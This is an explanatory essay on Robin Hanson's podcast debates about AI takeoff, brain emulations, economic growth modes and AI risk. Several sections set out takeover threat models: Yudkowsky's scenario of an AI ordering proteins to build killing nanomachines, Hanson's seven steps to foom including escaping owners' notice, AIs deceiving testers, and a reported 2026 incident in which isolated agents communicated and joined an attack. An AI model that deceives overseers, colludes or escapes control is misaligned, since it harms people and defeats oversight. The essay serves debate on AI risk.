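# Robin Hanson's podcast interviews on AI takeoff, brain emulations and AI risk

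## Hanson's approach to the future: the 80,000 Hours and Dwarkesh Patel interviews

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who writes about the far future, especially how society would change once machines could do the work that people do. He expects the change to be very large, but since 2008 he has argued that it will not begin with one AI system suddenly improving itself and taking over the world. This makes him one of the longest-standing critics of the people who worry most about AI. Much of the debate has taken place in podcast interviews, where hosts could challenge him.

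Hanson came to economics late. According to Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Why we have to lie to ourselves*, he earned a physics degree in 1981 and a master's in physics and philosophy of science at Chicago in 1984, then moved to Silicon Valley after reading about artificial intelligence. He worked on AI for nine years at Lockheed and NASA, began a doctorate at Caltech at 34, and finished it in 1997. He has since written *The Age of Em* and, with Kevin Simler, *The Elephant in the Brain*.

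An em, short for brain emulation, is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson complained that television writers put ems in an otherwise familiar world, when ems would disrupt society as much as the industrial or even the farming revolution did. Two more terms recur in his interviews. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Foom is a very fast takeoff in which one AI system improves itself until it is more powerful than the rest of the world combined.

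### The 2008 debate

Hanson's main opponent on foom has been Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The two debated foom on the blog Overcoming Bias, mostly in November and December 2008, and Haggstrom (2013) describes the resulting 730-page book. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) opens with an imaginary company that Hanson called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements private until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of success.

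Hanson's real test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in San Francisco. Engelbart foresaw how computing would develop years before almost anyone else, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed without displacing anyone. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users.

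Yudkowsky thought Engelbart was the wrong precedent. He argued that evolution produced brains and brains produced science, but science has not yet redesigned the brain, so the brain has stayed nearly the same while its inventions accumulated. An AI that could rewrite its own code would be improving the inventor itself, so each improvement would speed up the next. In his view, such a system would get nowhere until it passed some threshold of ability, after which it would improve explosively, or "foom".

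Hanson replied that economists already study which innovations raise growth rates, and that he would rather trust concepts thousands of researchers had used than a new, untested theory. He also imagined a different sequence, in which people might move from biological brains to ems within a century and take most of their accumulated knowledge and habits with them. Designed AI minds could come later, built partly from the same material. Values would keep changing throughout. When Yudkowsky asked for an example of a change Hanson could accept, Hanson suggested ems who are only mildly upset at dying because many recent copies of them live on.

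Engelbart's failure could not settle this, because it counts against a team of people who improve their tools, while Yudkowsky's claim was about a system that improves the inventor. The remaining dispute was largely about method. Hanson favored the outside view, which means forecasting from similar past cases rather than from a model of the case at hand. Yudkowsky denied that there were any similar past cases.

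Hanson has talked about AI on a great many shows since. *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, a list he keeps himself, has some twenty entries on AI risk for 2023 alone. The interviews that matter most here are these:

- EconTalk, 2011: at length on brain emulations and economic growth.
- 80,000 Hours, 28 March 2018: mostly on hidden motives, with about half an hour on forecasting and a single exchange on AI risk.
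- AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, 5 September 2019: entirely on AI risk and when AI might arrive.
- Dwarkesh Podcast's *Robin Hanson* (2020), 31 August 2020: a quarter of an hour on long-term planning, and no segment on AI.
- Bankless, 17 April 2023: at length on foom.
- Doom Debates, 2024: at length on whether AI will destroy humanity.

### Forecasting by scenario

Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, spends most of the 2018 episode on *The Elephant in the Brain* and its thesis that people hide their real motives from themselves as well as from others. When Wiblin turns to the future, Hanson says that historians need theory to learn much from documents, and he sees no reason not to apply the same theory to the future. This is his answer to the usual excuse for neglecting the future, which is that historians have documents and futurists have none. His physics professors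 taught him that social scientists were "just making it up". He thinks many technology forecasters still believe this, and so they write down whatever social consequences come to mind.

Hanson himself starts by fixing a technology scenario, meaning which technology appears, when, and in what form. He then takes the scenario as given and applies the simplest standard results that fit from economics, political science, psychology and other fields. He would rather use a prediction market, where people bet on an outcome and the price serves as its probability, than argue about which scenario is most likely. In *The Age of Em*, his worked example, he makes little effort to show that ems will come. He compares the result to weather forecasting, where physics predicts some things and also explains why others cannot be predicted.

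In Hanson's procedure, the forecaster should also work out the typical case before the extreme ones, because a scenario can depart from the typical along any of its many dimensions. Near the end of the interview, Hanson mentions a grant from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, to study a second scenario in the same style. He had not been sure he could conclude anything about it and was pleased to find that he could. He does not say what the scenario was.

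### How well the replies hold

Wiblin raised the familiar objection that past forecasters did no better than chance, though he added that critics tend to pick the silliest predictions, often by people who only wanted attention. In reply, Hanson described the time he spent, while at Lockheed and NASA, with Xanadu, a group trying to build something like the World Wide Web years before it existed. Its members foresaw the importance of links, the need for a global naming system for files, and the problem of keeping track of versions. But they added too many features and finished too late, and Tim Berners-Lee succeeded with something simpler. Afterwards, Hanson heard people say that nobody could have seen the Web coming. He concluded that foresight is possible but poorly rewarded, which would explain why so few people attempt it.

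Xanadu is a single case, and Hanson remembers it because it came partly true. It also supports his method less than it seems to, because the group was right about the design of the technology, while his method is meant for social consequences. The group did worse on those. It missed Amazon and social media, and it expected backward links from a document to its critics to promote criticism, which happened far less than it had hoped.

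Hanson's broader evidence has the same gap. He cites a study of more than 1,000 predictions of when technologies would appear. The predictions beat chance, but the error rate was high, and 5 to 10 percent of them concerned things that already existed. When Wiblin asked about predictions of social effects, Hanson knew of no formal dataset. He offered *Information Rules* by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian as an example. *Information Rules* applied established theory to internet business at the start of the dot-com boom and, in his view, got "an awful lot right". The book is a good example of the method, but the internet was already in use when it was written, while nobody has yet built an em.

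Dwarkesh Patel raised a related doubt at the start of his 2020 interview with Hanson, "The Long View". Hanson had written that no significant institution plans for the very long term, and Patel asked whether this was simply because the future is too unpredictable for such planning to work. According to an automatic summary of the recording, Hanson talked about discount rates, which express how little weight people give to later benefits, and about organizations, which rarely manage to accumulate resources for their own future because the people inside them have their own interests. This may explain why few people try to plan that far ahead, but it does not show that such planning would succeed. The rest of the episode, which appears to be Hanson's only one on the Dwarkesh Podcast, covers meditation, the 2020 election, remote work and academic life, and adds very little to his case about AI.

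Wiblin's second objection, which is more serious for anyone thinking about catastrophe, is that unlikely extremes may deserve the most attention because they carry the largest gains and losses. Hanson agreed that extremes matter but said that people who skip the typical case choose the wrong ones. Early observers of industry saw factories and feared that all of life would become regimented, even whom people married and what color they wore. Work did become more regimented than earlier generations would have tolerated, but people also grew rich enough to live as they pleased outside it. In hindsight, Hanson says, the dangers were environmental damage, weapons that could destroy the world, and a hostile global government. He blames the mistake on a lasting human obsession with domination. He thinks the same obsession leads people today to fear big companies when they should worry about a world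 economy so interdependent that it could all fail at once.

The example shows that vivid early fears are a poor guide. Even a patient study of the typical factory town might not have done better, since nuclear weapons came out of twentieth-century physics and no description of ordinary industrial life around 1800 would have included them. One of Hanson's own three dangers, the hostile world government, is also a fear of domination.

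Hanson's remark about AI came during a discussion of construal level theory, a body of psychology on how people think about near and distant things. According to the theory, people see distant things as simple and uniform and judge them by their own values, but they see near things as messy and attend to facts. Hanson complained that people discussing AI risk turn almost at once to which outcomes they would like, and skip how likely each outcome is and how it would come about. Wiblin suggested an innocent explanation, that facts about the far future are scarce, so people fall back on their preferences, which they do know. Hanson pointed to *The Age of Em* as proof that anyone willing to do the work can find a great deal of detail. He said readers had praised the book but then shown little interest in discussing its particulars.

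However, detail does not make a forecast accurate, and every detail in that book depends on ems arriving first. If distance makes people overconfident in simple theories, Hanson may be overconfident too, since he applies the simplest theory in each field to a civilization that does not exist. The complaint also poorly fits Yudkowsky, his best-known opponent, because much of what Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 was about how fast a self-improving system would grow, which is a question of fact.

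### Whether to work on AI risk now

The following year, Asya Bergal and Robert Long of AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI will develop, asked Hanson whether it was worth putting significant effort into reducing AI risk. He said AI would eventually deserve a good deal of effort, but this was probably the wrong time, because people will know more later and resources saved now leave more to spend then. Acting early needs a special argument, and foom provides one. If AI arrives all at once, in one place, on a date nobody can predict, and can't be influenced afterward, the only chance to act is beforehand. Hanson accepted that reasoning but doubted that AI would arrive this way. He noticed that many people had moved away from foom without offering another reason to act early. In 2023, on CSPI Podcast's *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, he still thought it was a waste of time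 to worry about controlling a superintelligence before anyone knew what one would look like.

Bergal argued instead that even if AI is far off, people could spend the time building a field of researchers who understand the problem. Hanson asked her to imagine people in the year 1000 founding a field to study nuclear war or police invasions of privacy. This comparison assumes that AI is very distant, which was the point in dispute. Hanson conceded as much, saying that a field makes sense once the time needed to build it roughly matches the time left.

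The argument therefore depends on how far away AI is and how much warning there will be. Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries. AI researchers tend to say 40 or 50 years when asked in general terms, but they give much longer estimates if the question is when most people will lose their jobs. Hanson put more trust in what veteran researchers say about progress in their own specialty over the past 20 years, which implied a far longer wait.

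Hanson thinks the amount of warning before AI arrives depends mainly on lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps. If the average wait for AI is two centuries and it comes in one lump, the chance is about 1 in 200 every year, including next year, and he agreed that half a percent is high enough to justify acting. If it comes in thousands of small steps, it will take roughly two centuries, and everyone will see it coming. He thinks the historical record fits the second case. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, and most citations in any academic field go to papers outside the small group of most-cited ones. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, seemed to him no larger a jump than others in 70 years of computing.

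The citation evidence is weaker than Hanson makes it sound. He says the pattern is the same in every field, so it cannot show whether AI is lumpier than the others. A person can also worry about foom without being sure of it. Someone who gave the one-lump picture a 1 in 10 chance and accepted Hanson's two-century timeline would still put about 1 percent on a sudden arrival within 20 years.

Bergal's best objection was that some forecasters estimate how much computation powerful AI would need and extrapolate the growth in hardware, which can give much earlier dates. Hanson replied that computers had long had more raw power than a cockroach but still could not do everything a cockroach does. He thought of intelligence as a large collection of specific tools, most of which someone has to build. He allowed that machine learning might change this if a general method, given enough data and hardware,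 could find the tools by itself. He also said that if current techniques were likely to reach broad human-level ability within 20 years, he would not object to safety research based on them. The general-purpose AI systems of the 2020s came largely from training neural networks with far more data and hardware, the route he had treated as less likely.

Hanson thought ten researchers working on AI risk might be enough and a hundred would be fine. He objected that far more people than that think only about AI when they think about the future. He wanted effort divided among scenarios roughly in proportion to their probability, with some extra for extreme consequences, and he imagined a book of 20 chapters with one on AI risk. This advice depended on how likely each scenario was, which he had preferred not to argue much about a year earlier, in 2018.

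He also feared that repeated false alarms would make the public disregard a true one, as he thinks has happened with space colonization enthusiasts. He cited computer security experts as people who warn soberly and keep their credibility, though he said most firms listen to them and then ignore their advice.

To change his mind, Hanson would want to see single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or experiments in which researchers varied a system's basic architecture separately from the effort put into its details. His view would stand if a better architecture improved performance by 10 percent, but if it improved performance by a factor of 10 or 100, one team could suddenly pull far ahead of all the others.

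## EconTalk, 2011: brain emulations, faster growth and falling wages

Hanson doubts that one team will suddenly pull far ahead in AI, but he expects the world economy to speed up abruptly. He argued for this speedup in January 2011 on EconTalk, a podcast hosted by the economist Russ Roberts. In *Roberts On Robots*, his account of the conversation, Hanson reports that they talked for over 90 minutes. Roberts said it might all sound crazy, but that Hanson made it sound plausible.

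### How fast the next economy might grow

Hanson divides history into growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. For most of the past he relies on population figures, because people lived near subsistence and extra output mostly fed extra people. He set out the numbers in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum. Two million years ago our ancestors numbered about 10,000, and when farming began there were about 4 million people. That is between eight and nine doublings, or about one every 230,000 years. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years, about 250 times as fast. World output now doubles about every 15 years, 60 times as fast as under farming.

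If another change of mode brings a similar speed-up, the doubling time would fall from 15 years to about three months (dividing by 60) or 22 days (dividing by 250). EconTalk's summary of the episode, however, gives a doubling time of two weeks, which would take a 390-fold speed-up. Hanson's 2008 article has the same problem. He wrote that the economy would double in "a week to a month", but doubling in one week would take a speed-up of about 780-fold.

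The missing factor comes from a different starting point. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted growth curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. In his preferred version of the model, industry's own doubling time is 6.3 years. He attributes the slower growth we see to the world still being partway through a long changeover from the farming mode.

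| Growth mode | Doubling time, rounded figures | Speed-up | Doubling time, preferred model | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 225,000 years | – | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 900 years | 250 | 909 years | 246 |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 | 6.3 years | 144 |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | 22 days to 3 months | 60 to 250 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 144 to 246 |

So Hanson did mean two weeks, but that estimate depends on the 6.3-year figure, which has not fit later growth well. Under the model's formula, output should have doubled about every 13 years between 2000 and 2019, but by Open Philanthropy's figures it took the whole 19 years. Starting from 15 years is safer and gives an answer of weeks to months. Hanson's more recent wording is closer to this. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to one of his later essays, quotes him as expecting an economy that doubles "every few months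 or faster", after a transition of roughly a decade that begins sometime in the next few centuries.

Two changes of mode are very few to generalize from. Hanson gets a third by adding the growth of animal brains before humans, which isn't economic growth. He also tried a simpler model, a sum of four exponential curves, which fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7 percent for his preferred model. In the simpler model the industrial revolution becomes two smaller steps, and the next doubling time could be anything from 18 days to four years. When he refitted both models using only the data up to 1900, the simpler one predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century and the preferred one predicted 22-fold, compared with actual growth of 37-fold.

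The record is an even weaker guide to timing. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as foraging or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson gets 2072 by using the brain era instead.

Other people read the same history as one continuous acceleration, with no separate modes, in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. *A note on historical economic growth*, an essay that leans toward that reading, finds no strong reason why modes should follow a regular pattern, but accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess if they do. Hanson wrote in the abstract of a later version of his paper that the record "weakly suggests" a much faster mode within a century. That seems about right, since growth rates have jumped by large factors before and could again, but the size and date of the next jump are close to guesswork.

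### Why brain emulation

Hanson arrived at his candidate for the cause of faster growth partly by ruling out others. Most innovations improve one small part of the economy, and improving the same part again brings smaller and smaller gains. He argued in 2008 that even radical nanotechnology would mainly cheapen the capital used in manufacturing, which was under 10 percent of US output. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that replaced human labor would have a far larger effect.

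He gave three reasons why such machines would also speed up growth. Factories could build workers much faster than parents and schools can raise them, which by itself might double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of computing falls faster than the economy grows, so workers made of computers would keep getting cheaper. And a larger computer industry would attract more research, which would make computers improve even faster.

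He thought ems were the likeliest route to such machines because nobody would have to understand intelligence first. In Horgan's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview for Scientific American, he compares it to running an old program on a new computer. A programmer can study what the program does and write a new one that behaves the same way, or can write an emulator that makes the new machine act like the old one and run the program unchanged. For a brain, this requires three technologies:

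- Scans of a brain, fine enough to show the location and type of each part of each cell.
- A model of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones.
- Computers cheap and fast enough to run all the cell models together.

In 2008 Hanson expected the scans and computers to be ready within a few decades but thought the cell models might take longer. He cited Project Blue Brain, which had modeled about 10,000 rat neurons, as a sign of progress.

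The physicist Steve Hsu responded to the EconTalk episode in *The Singularity and economic history* (2011). He agreed that copying the brain was the most plausible route, because evolution had already produced the design, but he thought it might well take more than 50 years, even with enough computing power. Hanson asked in a comment whether this meant the cell models would be ready last, which "alas" would make the transition more disruptive. Presumably he meant that if scanners and computers are already cheap when the last cell model arrives, ems could be cheap at once. Hanson had thought this order likely in 2008, which is in slight tension with his expectation that other kinds of AI will arrive in thousands of small steps.

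The economist Arnold Kling had objected on Econlib in 2008 that a brain depends on the body's experience, so an emulator could not catch a baseball with a body it had never lived in. One of his readers pointed out that the scanned brain had lived in that body, and a good enough copy would include what it had learned.

### What copyable workers do to wages

Hanson guessed that the first em might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy of it millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Competing employers would keep adding copies as long as an em earned them more than it cost to run, which would push the wage down close to the cost of an em's computer, energy and cooling. Humans doing the same job couldn't charge more than that, and that wage may well be too low to cover their food and housing, so they would have to live on what they own. Hanson thinks those who own shares and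 land would do very well, because their investments would grow about as fast as the economy.

One of Roberts's two main doubts was that the mind might be more than its physical parts. He called Hanson's view reductionist and said that, as a religious person, he could imagine something that nobody can observe. Hanson replied that brains are made of the same familiar matter as everything else, and that scientists know well how the parts interact locally. He concluded that a good enough model of the parts and their connections must behave like the original.

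This reply is sound if physics explains everything, but Roberts questioned that premise. The reply also doesn't settle how good "good enough" has to be, which is the harder practical question. The wage argument, however, only requires that ems can do the work, whether or not they are conscious.

Roberts also doubted that wages would fall. Cheap workers can raise the pay of other workers whose skills complement theirs, and Roberts did not think that cheap immigrant labor lowers wages. Hanson asked him to imagine trillions of immigrants waiting offshore, willing to work for a dollar an hour. If the country let in as many as wanted to come, he said, wages would fall to a dollar an hour. Roberts answered that there are "all these complicated secondary effects", and Hanson replied that, all things considered, wages would still be likely to fall.

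Hanson's comparison works only if the newcomers can do nearly every job. He conceded this in 2008, when he pictured tasks as a landscape and the abilities of machines as a rising sea. Cars ruined saddle makers but raised the pay of machinists and designers, and until then the gains from machines had mostly outweighed the losses. He expected that to change when the sea reached a wide plateau, where a small improvement in machines would let them take over a vast number of jobs at once. Ems would have this effect because they would be about as good as people at most tasks. Hanson therefore has the better argument about ems. Roberts is right about machines that do some jobs well and others badly, and he may be right about a few jobs in an em economy too, since Hanson allowed that some rich people might still pay for human servants and entertainers.

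### Caplan's criticism of *The Age of Em*

Hanson expanded the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em*, in 2016. In the book, employers mostly copy the few hundred most productive humans. Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason, published a ten-point attack on the book at Econlib that June. On Voices in AI's *Episode 60*, Hanson said a typical em would run at about 1,000 times human speed.

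Caplan's main economic objection was to the book's growth estimate. Its working estimate is that the economy would double every month, which would multiply it about 4,000-fold in a year. Besides the historical pattern, Hanson cited a 3D printer that could make half of its own parts in three days. Even if the other half took ten times as long, he argued, the printer might copy itself in about five weeks. Caplan answered that zoning, regulation and scarce resources would hinder growth, and that humans would slow down any task that ems did badly.

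In an exchange that Caplan posted on Econlib (2016), Hanson replied that people could have said the same before farming and before industry. He added that a city or nation that cleared away the obstacles might quickly dominate the world, so somebody would have a strong motive to do it. Caplan answered that for the economy to double every month, people would have to overcome more and more obstacles, faster and faster. He put the odds of that at one in a million, even if ems arrived. In a shorter summary on Econlib (2016), he said the economy would never double even in a single year. Yudkowsky, Hanson's old opponent, took Hanson's side in the comments and asked which bottleneck's capacity no advance in technology could double within a year.

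Caplan is right that we can learn little about mines, power stations and permits from a self-copying printer, which makes monthly doubling look doubtful. But odds of one in a million are far too low, because the economy's growth rate has already twice risen 60-fold or more.

Hanson hoped in the book that ems would leave ordinary humans alone, as workers today leave retirees alone, because both groups would depend on the same laws and markets and have social ties. Caplan objected to this too, pointing out that many generations of ems would pass in a calendar year. If each generation had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, he put the risk at about 40 percent a year. That figure assumes about 100 generations a year. At 1,000 times human speed, with 25 years to a generation, there would be 40, and the risk would be 18 percent, which is still high. Hanson answered that he had offered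 a reasonable hope, not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what came after the em era, which might last only a year or two. Caplan made up the 0.5 percent figure, but Hanson gave no reason to think the true one is lower.

They also disagreed about whether owners would torture ems to make them work. Hanson said threats of pain help only with the most routine physical labor, and that nobody gets the best out of top professionals that way. Caplan thought this was true only of workers who can quit, and cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb quickly in fear of execution. *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), a blog post, called some of Hanson's historical claims in the argument "simply wrong".

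### Whether ems will come first

Emulation is still decades away, according to PulseAugur's *Whole brain emulation unlikely to aid AI transition, study finds*, an automatic summary of an analysis based on a 2025 report on the state of the field. According to the summary, preparing and scanning a brain would also be slow and expensive, and running the emulation would take so much computing that purpose-built AI would be cheaper.

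In 2016 Hanson gave at least a 5 percent chance that his book's analysis would prove a useful guide to the future, and about three years later he raised this to 80 percent. He reasoned that no single team was likely to invent an AI that could do everything, so there would still be jobs for ems whenever they arrived. He thought the book would be relevant even if ems earned only 10 percent of world income. This claim is easier to satisfy than his original one because it no longer requires ems to come first.

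He also bet on that stronger claim, against Matthew Barnett, who expects AI built from scratch to arrive before ems. Barnett asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus who would win, and the 71 who answered gave Hanson a 3 percent chance.

Hanson's economic forecasts could still hold if he lost the bet. He said in 2008 that his growth forecast needed only machines that could do most important mental tasks as well as people, however they were made, and the same is true of his forecast of falling wages. Losing would do more damage to his hope that humans could retire safely, which depended partly on the new workers being copies of people, with ties to the humans they left behind.

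## Bankless, 2023: the case against a sudden AI takeover

By 2023 Hanson was defending the hope that humans could retire safely in a world run by AI systems that are not copies of human brains. He did so on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast hosted by Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman. The hosts had earlier invited Yudkowsky to talk about ChatGPT, and he told them that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. According to *Full Transcript*, a written version of that episode, he imagined a lab building an AI good enough to write its own successor. The AI emails instructions to a company that makes proteins to order, uses the results to build microscopic machines, and a couple of days later everybody on Earth dies in the same second. The hosts dropped the rest of their agenda, and Adams compared the conversation to hearing a terminal diagnosis from an honest doctor.

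The Bankless hosts wanted another opinion after their episode with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and they released *Eliezer is Wrong. We're NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson* on 17 April 2023. Hanson had not heard Yudkowsky's episode, so he responded to the position he knew from their debate in 2008 and afterward.

### What foom requires

Hanson began with an ordinary AI system, one among many, whose owner asks it to improve itself. He then went through what has to happen before it kills everyone. His account on Bankless comes to about seven assumptions, each of which he doubts:

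1. The system finds a way to improve itself that is far better than any existing method. Most progress consists of many small gains, but this one would have to outdo all the other AI systems in the world put together.
2. The method works across a very wide range of tasks. Most innovations help with only a few.
3. The method keeps working over many orders of magnitude, perhaps ten. Most innovations run out, and people then have to look for another.
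4. The owners do not notice. Companies usually watch and test their systems, and at the start this one is no stronger than thousands of others that people could use to stop it.
5. The system becomes an agent, meaning that it pursues goals of its own across many situations. Most AI systems are tools. A program that plans car routes could become superhuman at that without forming any plans for the world, and people who built an agent on purpose would know to watch it closely.
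6. Its goals change radically, until it has no use for humans except as a source of atoms. Hanson saw no reason to think that goals usually change this much as a system grows.
7. It escapes control and stays a single power with no internal conflicts. Every large organization people know of has trouble coordinating its parts, and Hanson complained that storytellers simply assume AIs would have none.

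Hanson had published much the same case three days earlier in his Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). *What are reasonable AI fears*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the essay, quotes a passage that puts the chance of the whole scenario at "much less than one percent".

### Why one system would not race ahead

That spring Hanson explained his doubts about sudden self-improvement more fully to the writer Richard Hanania, host of the CSPI Podcast. According to Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson called any ordinary corporation a superintelligence of sorts, because it can do far more than one person. He said corporations also try to improve themselves, but none has taken over the world. He argued that investors already put money wherever improvement is cheapest, so if smarter organizations reliably grew faster, a fund could beat the market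 just by buying the smartest companies.

Hanson also doubted that intelligence is a single quantity that a system can increase. In a 2011 parody that Hanania read aloud, somebody discovers a theory of "betterness", uses it to become better at everything, including betterness theory, and soon can rule the world. Hanson also drew on the AI researcher Douglas Lenat's argument that most useful knowledge is specific. People who run a coal plant need some thermodynamics, but they also need to know where the pipes go and who works which shift. Even a computer that thinks quickly has to learn such things from the world, which is slow. Hanson applied this argument to the microscopic machines in stories like Yudkowsky's. The engineer Eric Drexler had shown in the 1980s that physics allows them, but nobody has the first machine that could build the rest, and Hanson thought that developing it might take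 years of laboratory trial and error.

Corporations are a weak comparison, because they cannot copy their best employee a million times or run that employee at 1,000 times normal speed. Hanson's own em scenario depends on both, so he accepts that software minds could speed things up enormously, but he denies that one owner would get most of the benefit. He told Hanania that the largest innovations, which led to humans, farming and industry, sped up the whole world rather than one tiny part of it. That is fair for industry, but the arrival of humans mostly benefited humans, not other species such as chimpanzees.

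### How the odds multiply

Much of the argument's force comes from the number of assumptions. Hanson gave no probability for each, so these figures are only illustrative. If seven independent steps each have a 50 percent chance, the chance of all seven happening is 0.8 percent. At 90 percent each, it is 48 percent. To get below 1 percent, the steps must have an average chance of about 52 percent or less, so someone who finds each step fairly likely will get a much higher total than Hanson did.

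The steps are also unlikely to be independent. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a system's ability to improve itself would probably produce sudden progress. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that Yudkowsky is right about how intelligence works, and that each step is 90 percent likely if he is right and 46 percent likely if he is wrong. The average chance of a step is still about 50 percent, but the chance of all seven rises from 0.8 percent to about 5 percent.

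Disaster also doesn't require all seven. In the scenario Yudkowsky described on Bankless, a lab is trying to build a more powerful AI, perhaps with ten times as much hardware as before, so its owners could notice the improvement and be delighted. The AI's goals need not change either, if its makers never managed to instill the ones they wanted. In *What are reasonable AI fears*, another discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader took this to be part of Yudkowsky's argument. Another replied that training had visibly given GPT-4 roughly the values its makers chose. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, described a takeover without any foom, in which people gradually hand power to AI systems that only appear to share their aims.

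Events by late 2026 support some of Hanson's doubts and undermine others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier, and Chinese developers are some months behind, which is much closer to the crowded field Hanson expected than to a single runaway system. But companies now deliberately build and sell general agents as common products, so his point that most AI systems are narrow tools is much less reassuring. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents communicated with one another when they were supposed to be isolated, and many joined an attack on another company. The incident seems to weaken Hanson's assumptions that owners would notice such behavior early and that AIs would have trouble cooperating.

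No system has outgrown the rest of the world, so none of this is foom. In the illustration, treating the agent step as certain raises the overall probability only from 0.8 percent to 1.6 percent. Hanson's strongest remaining objection is that one system is unlikely to get so far ahead of its rivals.

### Descendants with other values

The hosts objected that what Hanson called unlikely had already happened with humans. Evolution favored creatures that spread their genes, and it produced humans, who dominate the other animals and pursue many aims unrelated to spreading genes.

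Hanson agreed that something like this would happen again, and said it would not require a foom. Parents try to pass on their culture, but within the last thousand years people have abandoned many of their ancestors' religions and clan loyalties. Once people can design minds, their descendants could differ from them far more. He made the same case that spring in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, on Overcoming Bias. There he expected technology and the economy to change more than 50 times as fast within a century or so. Culture has roughly kept pace with them in the past, so people alive then might have to share the world with descendants whose values are very foreign to them.

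On Bankless he named four differences between this future and Yudkowsky's:

- how fast the change comes
- whether there is one successor or billions
- how far the successors' values move from ours
- whether they respect property

This is a fair account of history, but it weakens Hanson's list of unlikely steps. That list included a radical change of goals, and now he was treating a large change as normal, given enough time. He also expects change to speed up, so that a decade could bring as much as a thousand years does now. The comparison with cultural change is little comfort to the hosts, who were worried about being killed.

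One host then said that children at least start from their parents, while a new AI has no evolutionary history and so inherits no values. Hanson replied that companies do not pick programs at random from all possible programs. The language models of the time imitated people, and firms would design AIs to fill jobs people had held. An AI lawyer, for example, would have to talk to clients somewhat as a human lawyer does. When the host answered that children resemble their parents because of biology, Hanson said anthropologists had found that people think and behave very differently depending on the culture they grow up in.

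Language models are trained on human writing, which supports Hanson here. But an AI that has learned to behave like a good lawyer might behave differently with more power or less supervision. In Quillette, Hanson accepted that AIs might deceive people whenever they could get away with it. He said the same is true of humans, which is why organizations test for deception and watch more closely when conditions change. These checks work as long as the testers can understand what they are testing.

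### Why nobody robs the retirees

Hanson's main protection for humans is the law and property rights that he expects many AIs with different aims to need to keep the peace among themselves. This protection does not require AIs to share human values. As in *The Age of Em*, humans would retire and live on their savings under the same law as the AIs. Today's workers could kill all the retirees and take what they own, he said, but everyone would then wonder who was next, because the institutions that protect retirees also protect everyone else. Yudkowsky's lone AI has no rivals to fear, so it can take what it likes. Hanson thought its lack of rivals mattered more than whether its goals were strange.

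Similarly, he told Hanania that someone choosing a foreign country to retire to should care more about whether people there obey the law than about whether they share the retiree's values. He also rejected the idea that a smarter agent is harder to control. Economists have long studied how employees and managers exploit the people they work for and have found several conditions that make the problem worse, but intelligence is not one of them. However, those studies are about humans, whose abilities differ far less from one another than a superintelligence's might from a human's.

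The comparison with retirees leaves out some of what protects them. Retirees vote, most workers expect to grow old, and many workers have parents who already have. An AI will never become a human pensioner, so it has less reason to see an attack on humans as a threat to itself. Similarly, settlers have often taken land from native peoples while keeping property secure among themselves. A commenter on Overcoming Bias added that an AI that expects to last forever would suffer the losses of a fight once but benefit permanently from having no rivals.

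Hanson gave a partial answer when the hosts asked whether a war between humans and robots was more likely than a takeover by one superintelligence. He said it was far more likely, but that people can divide in countless ways, such as old against young or engineers against marketers. Future alliances might well have humans and AIs on both sides. One host thought such mixed alliances were unlikely because robots competing for the same resources would be too obvious an enemy. Hanson's law would protect humans best if AIs kept needing human allies, which is doubtful once human labor and skill are worth little.

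Retirement also requires savings. In Quillette, Hanson divided the world into AIs, people who own AIs or the things AIs need, and everyone else, and he put almost everyone alive in the last group. He wrote that if AI suddenly took most jobs, most humans might starve without enough charity. He proposed insurance against such job losses that would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of AI-related assets. He preferred this to a basic income paid from local taxes because the new wealth might be concentrated in a few countries. The insurance could work, but people would have to buy it before they needed it, and the contracts would have to survive the upheaval.

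Hanson gave the best example of how people could lose without any crime. He told the hosts that economics does not promise that nobody will kill you, and that besides murder, war and revolution, there is displacement. Cars outcompeted horses, the number of horses fell substantially, and most horses today are pets. Nothing was stolen from the horses, and no court could have helped them, because they owned nothing. People who live on wages and own very little are more like the horses than like Hanson's retirees.

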